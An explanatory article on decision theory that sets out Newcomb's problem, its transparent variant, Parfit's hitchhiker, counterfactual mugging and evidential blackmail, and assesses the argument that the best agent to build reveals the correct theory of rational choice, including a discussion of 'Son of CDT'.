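# The "which agent would you build?" argument in decision theory

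## The problems and the decision theories involved

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. The main rival theories give the same advice in most situations. They disagree in a small family of problems in which somebody predicts what the agent will do and sets her rewards accordingly. The "which agent would you build?" argument is about those problems. Suppose a programmer writes an agent's code before the predictor examines it. The programmer does better by writing an agent that will later turn down money it could take. Some decision theorists conclude that such an agent chooses rationally, and that any theory that implies otherwise must be wrong. Others reply that it can be rational to build an agent that sometimes chooses irrationally.

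### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and first published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if he expected her to take both. The contents are now fixed, and she can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

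In *Functional Decision Theory*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. They let dollars stand for utility, the measure of how much the agent values an outcome, so each extra dollar is worth the same to her however rich she gets.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational act is one whose performance is the best news about results. If the agent learned that she had one-boxed, she would be 99% confident that box B held the million. If she learned that she had two-boxed, she would put that chance at 1%. So the values are:

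- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A follower of EDT therefore takes one box. (Anyone who checks these figures against Yudkowsky and Soares will find $999,000 for one-boxing in their discussion of EDT. It is a slip, and $990,000 appears a few pages later.)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational act is one that can be expected to cause the best results. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If p is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes.

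An agent who knows that she follows CDT, and who trusts the predictor to have worked this out, should set p, the probability that the box is full, at only 1%. Under CDT, two-boxing is then worth $11,000 and one-boxing $10,000. Under EDT, two-boxing is also worth $11,000, but one-boxing is worth $990,000. The values for one-boxing differ because an agent using CDT keeps the probability of a full box at 1% when she considers taking one box, while an agent using EDT raises it to 99%.

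Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes a version by the philosopher James Joyce that makes the causal reasoning more intuitive. A rich psychologist who is good at predicting people stops the agent on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. On the previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in her account if he thought she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he thought she would accept. Refusing the bill on Monday does not change what he has already deposited.

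### One formula and two ways of supposing

Followers of both theories maximise expected utility. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, slightly simplified, the expected utility of an act is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

Here a is a single act available to the agent in her situation, o is a possible outcome, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and x is whatever the agent has observed so far. The sum runs over the possible outcomes. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o on the supposition that she does a, and it is the only term on which CDT and EDT disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that these probabilities depend on the option under evaluation, and that causal decision theorists take the dependence to be causal while others take it to be evidential.

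EDT uses an ordinary conditional probability, P(o | x, a). The agent adds "I do a" to her evidence and works out how likely each outcome is given that evidence. This changes the probability of everything that correlates with the act, including a prediction that somebody made last week. If she is already certain that she will not do a, the conditional probability is undefined, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's statement of EDT she leaves that act out of consideration.

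Under CDT the term is P(o | x, do(a)), where "do" is an operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It works on a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to both her act and the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. The act and the contents together determine her payoff. To evaluate do(one-box), the agent sets the act to one-boxing, cuts the arrow into it, and recalculates only what lies downstream. This includes her payoff but not the contents of the box, so their probability stays the same.

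In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares write the formulas for EDT and CDT in terms of states of the world, such as "box B is full". The formulas differ only in that EDT weights each state by P(s | a) and CDT by P(s | do(a)). Philosophers have defined causal dependence in several other ways, and CDT gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem under any definition that makes the contents of box B causally independent of the choice.

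### Three further cases

In the transparent Newcomb problem both boxes are see-through, so the agent knows what the predictor did before she chooses. He now puts the million in box B if he predicts that she would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. Greene traces the case back to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A follower of CDT who sees two full boxes takes both, for the same reason as before. So does a follower of EDT, because she can already see the million and one-boxing would give her no further evidence that it is there. Both compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. A predictor who can follow this reasoning leaves box B empty, so followers of either theory will nearly always find it empty and get $1,000.

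In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying when she promises to pay. The agent values survival at the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in the city, a follower of CDT would refuse to pay because she would gain nothing by it. A follower of EDT would also refuse, because she already knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only that she will be $1,000 poorer. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will most likely leave them behind.

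Yudkowsky and Soares call the hitchhiker problem precisely equivalent to the transparent Newcomb problem, and it nearly is. The traveller loses $1,000 by being rescued and paying, nothing by being rescued and keeping the money, and $1,000,000 by dying. Adding $1,001,000 to each outcome gives $1,000,000, $1,001,000 and $1,000, which are the Newcomb payoffs for taking one full box, taking both full boxes, and taking both when box B is empty. The difference is that an agent who sees that box B is empty still has a choice, while a traveller left in the desert has none. Some philosophers who would take both boxes would nevertheless pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that they are swayed by the vivid picture of death in the desert, or by the thought of betraying someone who saved their life. In the problem, the agent has no such scruples and cares only about the listed payoffs.

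Vladimir Nesov published the last case in 2009 under the title *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being who is perfectly honest and very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. She learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. She will never meet Omega again, and paying will change nothing else.

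Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the internet forum where Nesov posted the case, explains that followers of CDT and EDT both refuse at this point. The article assumes that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that she is a simulation Omega is running to predict her. Counterfactual mugging is more demanding than the other cases because an agent who pays Omega knows she will get nothing back. In the other cases, someone who takes one box on seeing two full ones still leaves with a million dollars, and a hitchhiker who pays is at least alive.

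### Acts and policies

So far the theories have assessed acts. A policy is a complete rule that says what the agent does in each situation she might observe. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, defines it formally as a function that assigns to every possible observation one of the actions available there. In the original Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses, so a policy amounts to a single act. In the transparent version she may see box B full or see it empty, and she has two possible responses to each sight. That makes four policies:

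| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected value before the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| one-box | two-box | $990,010 |
| one-box | one-box | $990,000 |
| two-box | two-box | $11,000 |
| two-box | one-box | $10,010 |

The values follow from Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas for the 99% predictor. In the top row, the predictor is right with probability 0.99, and the agent sees a full box B and takes the million. With probability 0.01 he is wrong, and she sees an empty box B and takes the $1,000 from box A. The expected value is $990,000 + $10 = $990,010. The policy in the second row is worth $10 less because the agent leaves the $1,000 even when box B is empty.

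Followers of CDT and EDT end up in the third row. Whatever they see, taking both boxes gets them $1,000 more than taking one, so taking both is the better response to either observation. Yet the third row is worth $979,010 less than the top one. This can happen because what the agent would do on seeing a full box affects how likely she is to see one, and comparing her options only after she sees the full box leaves out that effect.

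The right-hand column gives ex ante values, which are judged from a standpoint before the observations and, for a builder choosing an agent's code, before the prediction as well. A standpoint can be before the observations but after the prediction. For example, an agent might be standing outside the room after the predictor has finished but before she has looked at the boxes. If she reasons causally, she will still favour two-boxing whatever she finds, since the money is already in place or already missing. The values in the table are the ones that matter to somebody who can still affect the prediction.

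### UDT and FDT

A policy-level decision theory is one that evaluates policies first and counts an act as rational if the best policy contains it. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of this kind, and Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory is another. An agent who follows UDT ranks policies by her prior probabilities, the ones she had before taking any observation into account, and then does whatever the best policy prescribes for the situation she finds herself in. What she sees can still make a difference to what she does, as in the top row of the table, but it makes no difference to the probabilities she uses to rank the policies.

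Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagined a program that can read its own source code and asked what would happen everywhere that code runs if the program gave each possible output for the input it had received. Dai later found a fault in this version, which chooses the output for each input separately. In an example on LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent how it landed and offers her a choice of $10 or $20, but pays only if her answer matches the one she would have given for the other result. An agent who chooses each answer separately might pick $10 if she expects that she would have picked $10 had the coin landed the other way. An agent who chooses both answers together will always pick $20. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out the corrected version formally. The agent calculates the expected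 utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs without looking at her input, selects the best mapping, and only then looks up the output for her own case.

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision function, the rule that takes her from beliefs, goals and observations to an act, wherever anything computes that function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of her computes it too, much as two distant calculators can work out the same sum. So when she considers two-boxing, she supposes that the model also arrived at two-boxing, which makes box B 99% likely to be empty. Her expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT.

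In the transparent version she also one-boxes, even when she can see the million. She asks what her function should output when its input is "full box", without treating the sight of the million as settling how likely the box was to be full. If the function's output were to take both boxes, she would probably be looking at an empty box.

UDT and FDT lead to the same acts in all four cases. The agent one-boxes with opaque boxes, one-boxes on seeing two full transparent ones, pays the driver, and pays Omega. But under UDT she chooses a whole policy, while in FDT's main equation she chooses a single output for the observation she has made. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that runs over policies, so this difference is smaller than it looks. The deeper difference is in how the agent evaluates each possible choice. In Dai's UDT, which is closer to EDT, she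 conditions on the choice and sees what else becomes likely. In FDT, as in CDT, she intervenes on a diagram and recalculates what lies downstream, but FDT's diagram also contains mathematical facts, such as what her decision function returns for a given input.

Neither method of supposing is complete. If a function returns "one-box", it is mathematically impossible for it to return "two-box". Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory general account of how to reason from such an impossibility, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. A UDT agent needs probabilities for logical facts, including facts about her own outputs that she has not yet worked out. According to LessWrong, the treatment of such probabilities is not yet properly formalised. These gaps matter little in the four cases above, because each story stipulates how closely the prediction follows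 what the agent would do.

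## The argument from the builder's choice

The gaps in UDT and FDT matter to an agent that has to reason about what its own code might have returned. They matter much less to a programmer who has not written the code yet. She has several programs to choose from, and for each one she can work out what the predictor would expect and what the agent would earn. The argument starts from her choice:

1. A builder who fixes an agent's code before the prediction does best with an agent that follows the ex ante best policy.
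2. Agents that follow CDT or EDT do not always follow that policy.
3. The correct theory of rational choice is the one that the best agent to build would follow.
4. Therefore neither CDT nor EDT is correct, and some policy-level theory is.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what to build, and arithmetic can settle them case by case. Premise 3, the bridge premise, is the only one about how it is rational to choose.

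Premise 1 is close to a truism. An agent following any theory will respond in some way to each possible observation, and those responses make up a policy. So if the payoffs depend only on what the agent would do, no agent can do better than one that follows the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects policies can always act like one that first updates on its observations, but the reverse does not always hold.

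The argument requires that the builder want what the agent wants and have sensible prior probabilities. The predictor must respond to what the agent would do and not to how it decides, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by a "fair" problem. The predictor must also make his prediction after the builder has finished. If he made it before she started, a builder who reasons causally would see no point in building a one-boxer.

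To reach the conclusion, the builder has to compare agents over a wide range of problems. Newcomb's problem alone is not enough, because a machine that can only take one box earns as much in it as a follower of UDT, and nobody thinks that "take one box" is a theory of rational choice. Even a wide comparison can't separate two theories that lead to the same acts, as UDT and FDT do in all four of the cases described so far. The builder can therefore pick out at most a family of theories, which is why the conclusion refers only to "some policy-level theory".

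### What the builder calculates

For each policy π, the builder works out

V(π) = Σ P(s) × U(s, π)

Here s is a way things might turn out that does not depend on her choice of policy, such as the coin landing heads or the predictor being right. P(s) is its probability before any observation or prediction, and U(s, π) is the utility the agent gets by following π when s holds. The sum runs over every s, and she builds an agent with the highest-scoring policy.

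In Newcomb's problem the predictor is right with probability 0.99, whichever agent she builds. That gives:

- one-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxer: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A follower of EDT standing in front of the boxes gets the same two figures, but the builder can reach them without EDT. Writing a one-boxer causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, which gives the agent a 99% chance of a full box. CDT and EDT therefore agree about what the builder should do and disagree only about what the agent should do later.

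If her agent would only ever face this problem, she could install EDT. The transparent version is the first case where she shouldn't. An EDT agent's reason for one-boxing in the opaque case disappears once it can see the money, so it takes both boxes whether or not the million is there. That makes it worth only $11,000 to her, while an agent with the best policy is worth $990,010.

Counterfactual mugging leads to the same result. The builder chooses before Omega tosses the coin, when an agent that pays has an expected gain of $4,950 and one that refuses has an expected gain of zero. She would still build an agent that pays if Omega offered only $101 on heads, since heads and tails are equally likely and $101 is more than $100. But an EDT agent that has seen the coin land tails gives heads a probability of zero, so the size of the reward on heads doesn't affect its decision.

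In both cases, the builder wants an updateless agent, meaning one that keeps using her prior probabilities after it has observed something. She could get the same behaviour by writing an instruction for each observation, but then she would have to foresee every problem herself. An updateless agent can repeat her calculation whenever it meets a new problem.

### Where an EDT agent does worse than a CDT agent

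So far the EDT agent has done at least as well as the CDT agent. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) holds that EDT is flawed but that Newcomb's problem is the wrong place to look for the flaw, since cohesive decision theory and FDT agree with EDT there. A better place is a betting problem from *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (Arntzenius 2007), which involves a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) shortens the series to ten games.

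The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. Before each one, the agent must bet on one of the teams:

| | If the Yankees win | If the Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Just before the agent places each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win or lose it, but not which team will win.

An EDT agent that is told whether it will win its bet will bet on the Red Sox either way. If it is told it will win, a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a bet on the Yankees pays only $1. If it is told it will lose, a bet on the Red Sox loses $1 and a bet on the Yankees loses $2. Over ten games it can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7.

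A CDT agent ignores the announcement, because its bet has no effect on the game. Betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, and betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. The agent therefore bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 up.

The CDT agent's success depends on the assumption, which Arntzenius puts in a footnote, that the agent has no opinion about which bet it will place. If it were sure that it would back the Yankees and then heard that it would lose, it could infer that the Red Sox were about to win, and it would want to switch. The builder can reach the same answer without this assumption. Some policies are impossible because they can make every announcement false. For example, if an agent would back the Red Sox on hearing "you will win" and the Yankees on hearing "you will lose", the predictor cannot tell it anything true before a game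 that the Yankees are going to win. The opposite policy fails in the same way when the Red Sox are going to win. The only policies that always work are the two that back the same team regardless of the announcement, and backing the Yankees is worth $14 more over ten games.

The sums can be far larger than seven dollars. In a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail, an agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has read the agent's source code, can predict it perfectly, and knows whether there is a scandal. He sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent would pay on getting the message. The message explains all this.

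An EDT agent that gets the message pays. If it pays, there must be no scandal and it loses only $100 million. If it refuses, there must be a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and an agent that would pay gets the message whenever there isn't one:

- payer: 0.996 × (−$100 million) + 0.004 × (−$150 million) = −$100.2 million
- refuser: 0.996 × $0 + 0.004 × (−$150 million) = −$0.6 million

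A CDT agent refuses, and so does an updateless one. Here are the values of the three kinds of agent to a builder in all five problems:

| | CDT agent | EDT agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $0 | $0 | $4,950 |
| Ten baseball bets | $7 | −$7 | $7 |
| Evidential blackmail | −$0.6 million | −$100.2 million | −$0.6 million |

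The updateless agent does at least as well as the others in every row. These five examples are enough for premise 2, which requires only that CDT and EDT agents sometimes depart from the best policy, but they cannot show that the updateless agent will always do at least as well.

### FDT as a search over programs

One way to read FDT, at least in the version that runs over policies, is as a search over programs. Suppose someone writes the decision problem itself as a program that takes a policy as its input and returns a payoff. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the program has four steps:

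1. Run the policy and record the result as the prediction.
2. Put $1,000,000 in box B if the prediction is one-boxing, and nothing if it is two-boxing.
3. Run the policy again and record the result as the agent's choice.
4. Return the amount of money in whatever the agent took.

The search tries every available policy and keeps the one with the highest payoff. One-boxing returns $1,000,000 and two-boxing returns $1,000. Steps 1 and 3 run the same policy and must get the same answer, so the search needs no special account of how the prediction depends on the choice.

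In these terms, a follower of CDT adds a step between steps 3 and 4 that overwrites the agent's choice but not the prediction. With that step, changing the choice to two-boxing adds $1,000 whatever is in box B. The modified model would suit an agent whose hardware might malfunction at the last moment in a way the predictor could not foresee, but it is a poor model of an agent whose every choice comes from the code the predictor examined.

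This search describes the builder's problem, though it can make FDT seem like plain common sense. No one could run the search in general, since there may be infinitely many policies to try. Someone outside the program can try one policy after another and compare the results, but an agent inside it is already running one of them, so step 1 is over. The bridge premise implies that such an agent should choose as if it were still outside and doing the search. Writing the problem as code will not persuade someone who doubts that.

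### From the best agent to the correct theory

Some people who come to decision theory from AI want to know which decision theory would have good results if they built an intelligent agent that used it. Soares and Fallenstein have a similar practical aim. They want a formal account of what it is to make a good decision, which programmers can try to approximate when they design systems that will meet situations nobody has tested. They say in a footnote that whether this counts as decision theory is secondary.

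Soares and Fallenstein's main example is another blackmail problem. A researcher who can predict an agent perfectly from its code has made a virus that, once released, will cost them both at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is sure the agent will pay. An agent that would pay therefore loses $100 million, while one that would refuse loses nothing because he doesn't release the virus. Yet if the virus were already out, a CDT agent would pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein observe that "while CDT prescribes paying, it prescribes constructing agents which refuse."

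Up to this point they are giving advice to builders, and a defender of CDT can agree with all of it. But they then make a claim about the agent's own choice, saying that a theory which finds the best policy and tells the agent to act on it "better captures the notion of 'the best available action'".

They take the same step in their discussion of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A programmer who writes the code before it is copied should make it cooperate, because 2 is better than 1. A programmer who can rewrite one of the programs after the copying should make that one defect, because the other will not change. Soares and Fallenstein accept both pieces of advice. They then say that an agent in the dilemma would do better to cooperate if its opponent is guaranteed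 to act identically. This agent acts after the copying, like the second programmer, but its move can't change without its twin's changing too, as in the first programmer's case. The advice to the two programmers therefore does not settle which of them the agent should imitate.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the bridge more openly. They offer three reasons for one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem. The first is that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to one-box if they had advance notice. If it is rational to make a binding commitment, they argue, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had made it. The second is that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full, whereas economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. The third is that one-boxers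 get more utility. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two reasons depend on this one, because binding oneself or wearing a blindfold would be perfectly sensible if it led to more utility.

They then argue that anyone with a beloved daughter, even a follower of CDT, should be glad to hear that she follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. They suggest it would be strange if another theory were the correct theory of rationality, because loving parents would then have to hide decision theory textbooks from their children.

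Those parents are in much the same position as the builder, since they care how the daughter does and can influence how she will choose. A defender of CDT could agree that the parents should hide the books if predictors had not yet studied her, and deny only that this makes the books wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the bridge premise at this point mostly by appealing to the strangeness of that position. They also prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of action endorses, and they do not think a theory is a strong candidate if it advises its followers to stop using it.

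*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a much shorter version of the argument. CDT, EDT and FDT all aim to maximize expected utility, and the paper concludes that the most successful of them should be "the theory we go with" until someone finds a better one. "Go with" could mean "install in our agents" or "believe to be true", and the argument is much easier to accept if it means the former.

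### Three strengths of conclusion

Someone might draw three different conclusions from the builder's calculation. The most modest is that anyone building an agent that predictors will examine should make it follow the ex ante best policy. This is engineering advice and needs only premises 1 and 2. It leaves open whether the agent chooses rationally when it turns down $1,000.

A stronger conclusion is that a theory gains some support if the agent it is best to build would follow it. This requires a weaker bridge premise, on which the builder's choice is evidence about which theory is correct, though other considerations might outweigh it. Meacham argues along similar lines, asking when a decision theory is self-recommending, meaning that it ranks itself among the best theories to adopt. EDT is not self-recommending in the transparent Newcomb problem, because before the agent looks, EDT ranks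 a policy of one-boxing above the policy its followers will carry out. CDT fails in other cases. Meacham treats these failures as a prima facie reason to look for another theory, though perhaps not a decisive one.

He also describes cases in which failing to be self-recommending is not a fault. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads, and knows that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. Given what she knows now, the best policy for her later self is to bet on heads. But nobody would call her later self irrational for treating heads and tails as equally likely. Meacham gives similar examples in which the agent's values will change or she will give in to temptation. To exclude such cases, he considers only agents who expect to update properly on their evidence, keep the same values, and stick to their theory.

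A builder can be in the same position as the agent who will forget. If she has seen the coin land heads and her agent never will, she does best to build an agent that always bets on heads, but this doesn't show that always betting on heads is rational. So the bridge premise is false unless it is restricted to cases where the builder's advantage comes from choosing before the prediction, not from knowing something the agent doesn't.

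The strongest conclusion is that a choice is rational because it follows the ex ante best policy. Policy-level theorists want this criterion of rightness, which requires the full bridge premise, suitably restricted. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously aim for it. They write that FDT's consistent success in fair problems "suggests that FDT may be the correct normative theory of rational choice", but admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally or say exactly what it would mean for a decision theory to be optimal. The philosopher David Gauthier had earlier defended a similar criterion for dispositions.

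### How the argument differs from "why ain'cha rich?"

The builder's argument is easy to confuse with an older argument, which favours a theory because its followers end up richer. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000, and followers of CDT can predict this as well as anyone. Gibbard and Harper imagined the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Meacham says that if we expect followers of one theory to be generally richer than followers of another, we have a prima facie reason to favour the first theory.

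This older argument compares how agents fare on average, without supposing that anybody chose what kind of agent to be. *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on the philosopher Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, says everyone agrees that if you could decide before the prediction whether to reason causally, you should decide not to. But Newcomb's problem contains no such decision, because the agent's only choice comes long after the prediction.

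The builder's argument starts with the choice of which agent to build, which Newcomb's problem leaves out. The post compares the older argument to the claim that you should fly first class because people who fly first class are rich. Wealth and first-class travel are correlated, but buying the ticket will not make you rich. This objection does not apply to the builder's argument, because building a one-boxer causes the predictor to fill the box.

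The arguments also favour different theories. Ahmed uses "why ain'cha rich?" to support EDT. To the objection that followers of EDT end up poor in the transparent Newcomb problem and in the baseball bets, he replies that a result counts as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from her evidence when she chooses. An agent who can see that box B is empty cannot foresee getting a million from it, whatever she does, so on his account the case does not count against EDT. This reply does not help someone who wants to build EDT agents, because the builder chooses before there is anything to see and can foresee that an EDT agent will probably find the box empty.

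Arntzenius accepts all these winnings but draws no conclusion about rationality from them. He introduced the baseball bets to show that followers of CDT sometimes end up richer than followers of EDT, so "why ain'cha rich?" counts against both theories. He then considers people who take only one box even when they can see that both are full. They end up richer than followers of either theory, and he calls them insane. He could still agree that a builder should produce agents like them, because he rejects the inference from getting rich to being rational.

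## What a causal decision theorist would build

A builder who accepts CDT can build agents of that kind without giving up any of her views, as long as the predictor has not yet acted. Premise 1 includes this condition, since its builder fixes the code before the prediction. Without the condition, builders who accept different decision theories would build different agents.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition causes both the prediction and the act. Someone in front of the boxes can change only the act, but the builder's code sets the disposition and so affects both. A builder who accepts CDT would therefore build a one-boxer, as would one who accepts EDT.

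Now suppose that the predictor acted before the builder wrote anything. He could still be reliable if he knew her well enough to foresee what she would write, perhaps from her notebooks. Her habits of thought then influence both the prediction and the code, but the code has no effect on the prediction. A builder who accepts CDT therefore writes a two-boxer, which will get $1,000 more than a one-boxer would, whatever is in box B. A builder who accepts EDT still writes a one-boxer, because finding herself writing one is good evidence that the predictor foresaw it. The two builders disagree for the same reason as two agents in front of the boxes, so choosing the code instead of the act makes no difference if the prediction came before both.

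### When the builder does not know the date

A builder may be unsure which of these situations she is in. Let q be her probability that the predictor will examine the finished code, so that 1 − q is her probability that he has already acted. He is right 99% of the time when he examines the code. If he has already acted, p is the probability that he filled the box. A builder who accepts CDT keeps q and p the same for every agent she considers, since her code affects neither. The values are:

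- one-boxer: q × $990,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000
- two-boxer: q × $11,000 + (1 − q) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

When she subtracts the second from the first, the terms containing p cancel. The one-boxer's lead is $980,000 × q − $1,000, which is positive when q is greater than 1/980, or about 0.00102. So even a builder who is 99.8% sure that the predictor has already acted should write a one-boxer if her only other choice is a two-boxer. She risks $1,000 for a chance at $979,000. A less accurate predictor raises the threshold slightly, to 0.005 at 60% accuracy.

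But she has a better choice. She can write an agent that checks when the prediction was made, takes one box if the predictor examined the finished code, and takes both if he acted earlier. Its value is

q × $990,000 + (1 − q) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

This is $1,000 × (1 − q) more than the plain one-boxer is worth and $979,000 × q more than the two-boxer is worth. Here are some examples:

| Chance of a later prediction (q) | One-boxer's lead over a two-boxer | Date-checker's lead over a two-boxer |
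|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −$510 | $489.50 |
| 0.01 | $8,800 | $9,790 |
| 0.5 | $489,000 | $489,500 |
| 1 | $979,000 | $979,000 |

The date-checker is never worse than either of the others, so a builder who accepts CDT prefers it whatever value she assigns to q. Its advantage over a plain one-boxer is small when she expects a later prediction. At q = 0.99 the advantage is only $10, and she might leave out the date check if testing it would cost more.

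The agent must also be able to find out the date. If it can't, the builder again prefers the plain one-boxer whenever q exceeds 1/980. If it gets only a clue, such as a postmark that may be forged, she wants it to take one box whenever the clue leaves more than a 1 in 980 chance that the prediction came later. This assumes that the predictor also takes the clue into account. An agent built this way would take one box in nearly every case where it had any doubt about the date.

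### Son of CDT

This design is called "Son of CDT". According to the entry of that name in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, a CDT agent will write a Son of CDT if it can write the code for a new agent and expects that agent to face Newcomb's problem.

Checking the date is only a rough version of what such an agent does, because the builder cares about whether a prediction depends causally on her code. A predictor who acts next year but relies entirely on a file about the builder that he closed last year counts as early. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes Newcomblike problems as those in which a decision can correlate with outside events that the act does not physically cause, perhaps because somebody is predicting the agent or because another agent resembles it. Son of CDT takes account of such a correlation only if it runs through the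 code its builder wrote.

The clearest examples involve copies. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) describes two deterministic AI systems that are exact copies and receive identical inputs in separate rooms. Each wants money only for itself, and can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000. They will make the same choice, so they will end up with either $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. A CDT agent takes the $1,000 because its choice has no effect on what the other system chooses.

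Like the first programmer in Soares and Fallenstein's dilemma, a builder who finishes before the copying can prevent this by writing an agent that sends the million. But suppose two identical builders in separate laboratories each write an agent, and the agents then play this game without being able to read each other's code. The builders now face the twins' problem themselves. If they accept CDT, each reasons that her choice won't affect what the other's agent does, and that her own agent will be $1,000 better off taking the thousand. Both therefore write agents that take it, although each agent would have received $1,000,000 if both builders had written agents that send the million.

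UDT agents, by contrast, treat a reliable predictor or a perfect twin in the same way wherever the correlation came from:

| Situation | CDT agent | Son of CDT | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor examines the finished code | two-boxes | one-boxes | one-boxes |
| Predictor uses an old file on the builder | two-boxes | two-boxes | one-boxes |
| Twin copied from the finished code | takes $1,000 | sends the million | sends the million |
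| Twin written separately by an identical builder | takes $1,000 | takes $1,000 | sends the million |

It is easy to miss the difference between the last two columns. In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, a reader called Dweomite imagined two followers of CDT, Alice and Bob, who realise that they would benefit from committing themselves to one-boxing. They decide to commit at once, for the whole class of such problems, and after a good deal of mathematics arrive at something much like UDT without ever doubting CDT. Another reader, dxu, replied that they would only get as far as Son of CDT. They would take one box if Omega made his prediction after they had worked out their new theory, and both boxes if he made it before they talked, even if he had foreseen how the talk would end. (dxu also doubted whether anyone understands Son of CDT well enough to be sure how it behaves.)

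Nesov, whose counterfactual mugging appeared earlier, argued in the same discussion that a CDT agent behaves as if it did not care about events outside its causal future, rather than merely being unable to control them. More events fall into this category as time passes. An agent that rewrites itself as Son of CDT stops losing parts of its values but does not recover those it has already lost. So a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors has a reason to rewrite itself quickly. If a predictor finishes his work on Monday and the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, the new agent will still take both boxes from him.

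Soares and Fallenstein give a version of their blackmail problem that illustrates the same point. The researcher obtains the agent's original code, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He predicts from the original code what the agent will do with that chance. A CDT agent takes the probability of release as given, so it sees no causal benefit in becoming an agent that refuses to pay. It remains an agent that pays, and the researcher, having foreseen this, releases the virus.

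### Intervening on a decision and on a decision rule

CDT and UDT must differ in more than whether they choose acts or policies, which is how people often describe the difference. The twin builders choose entire programs and still end up with $1,000 each. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a way to separate the parts of the difference.

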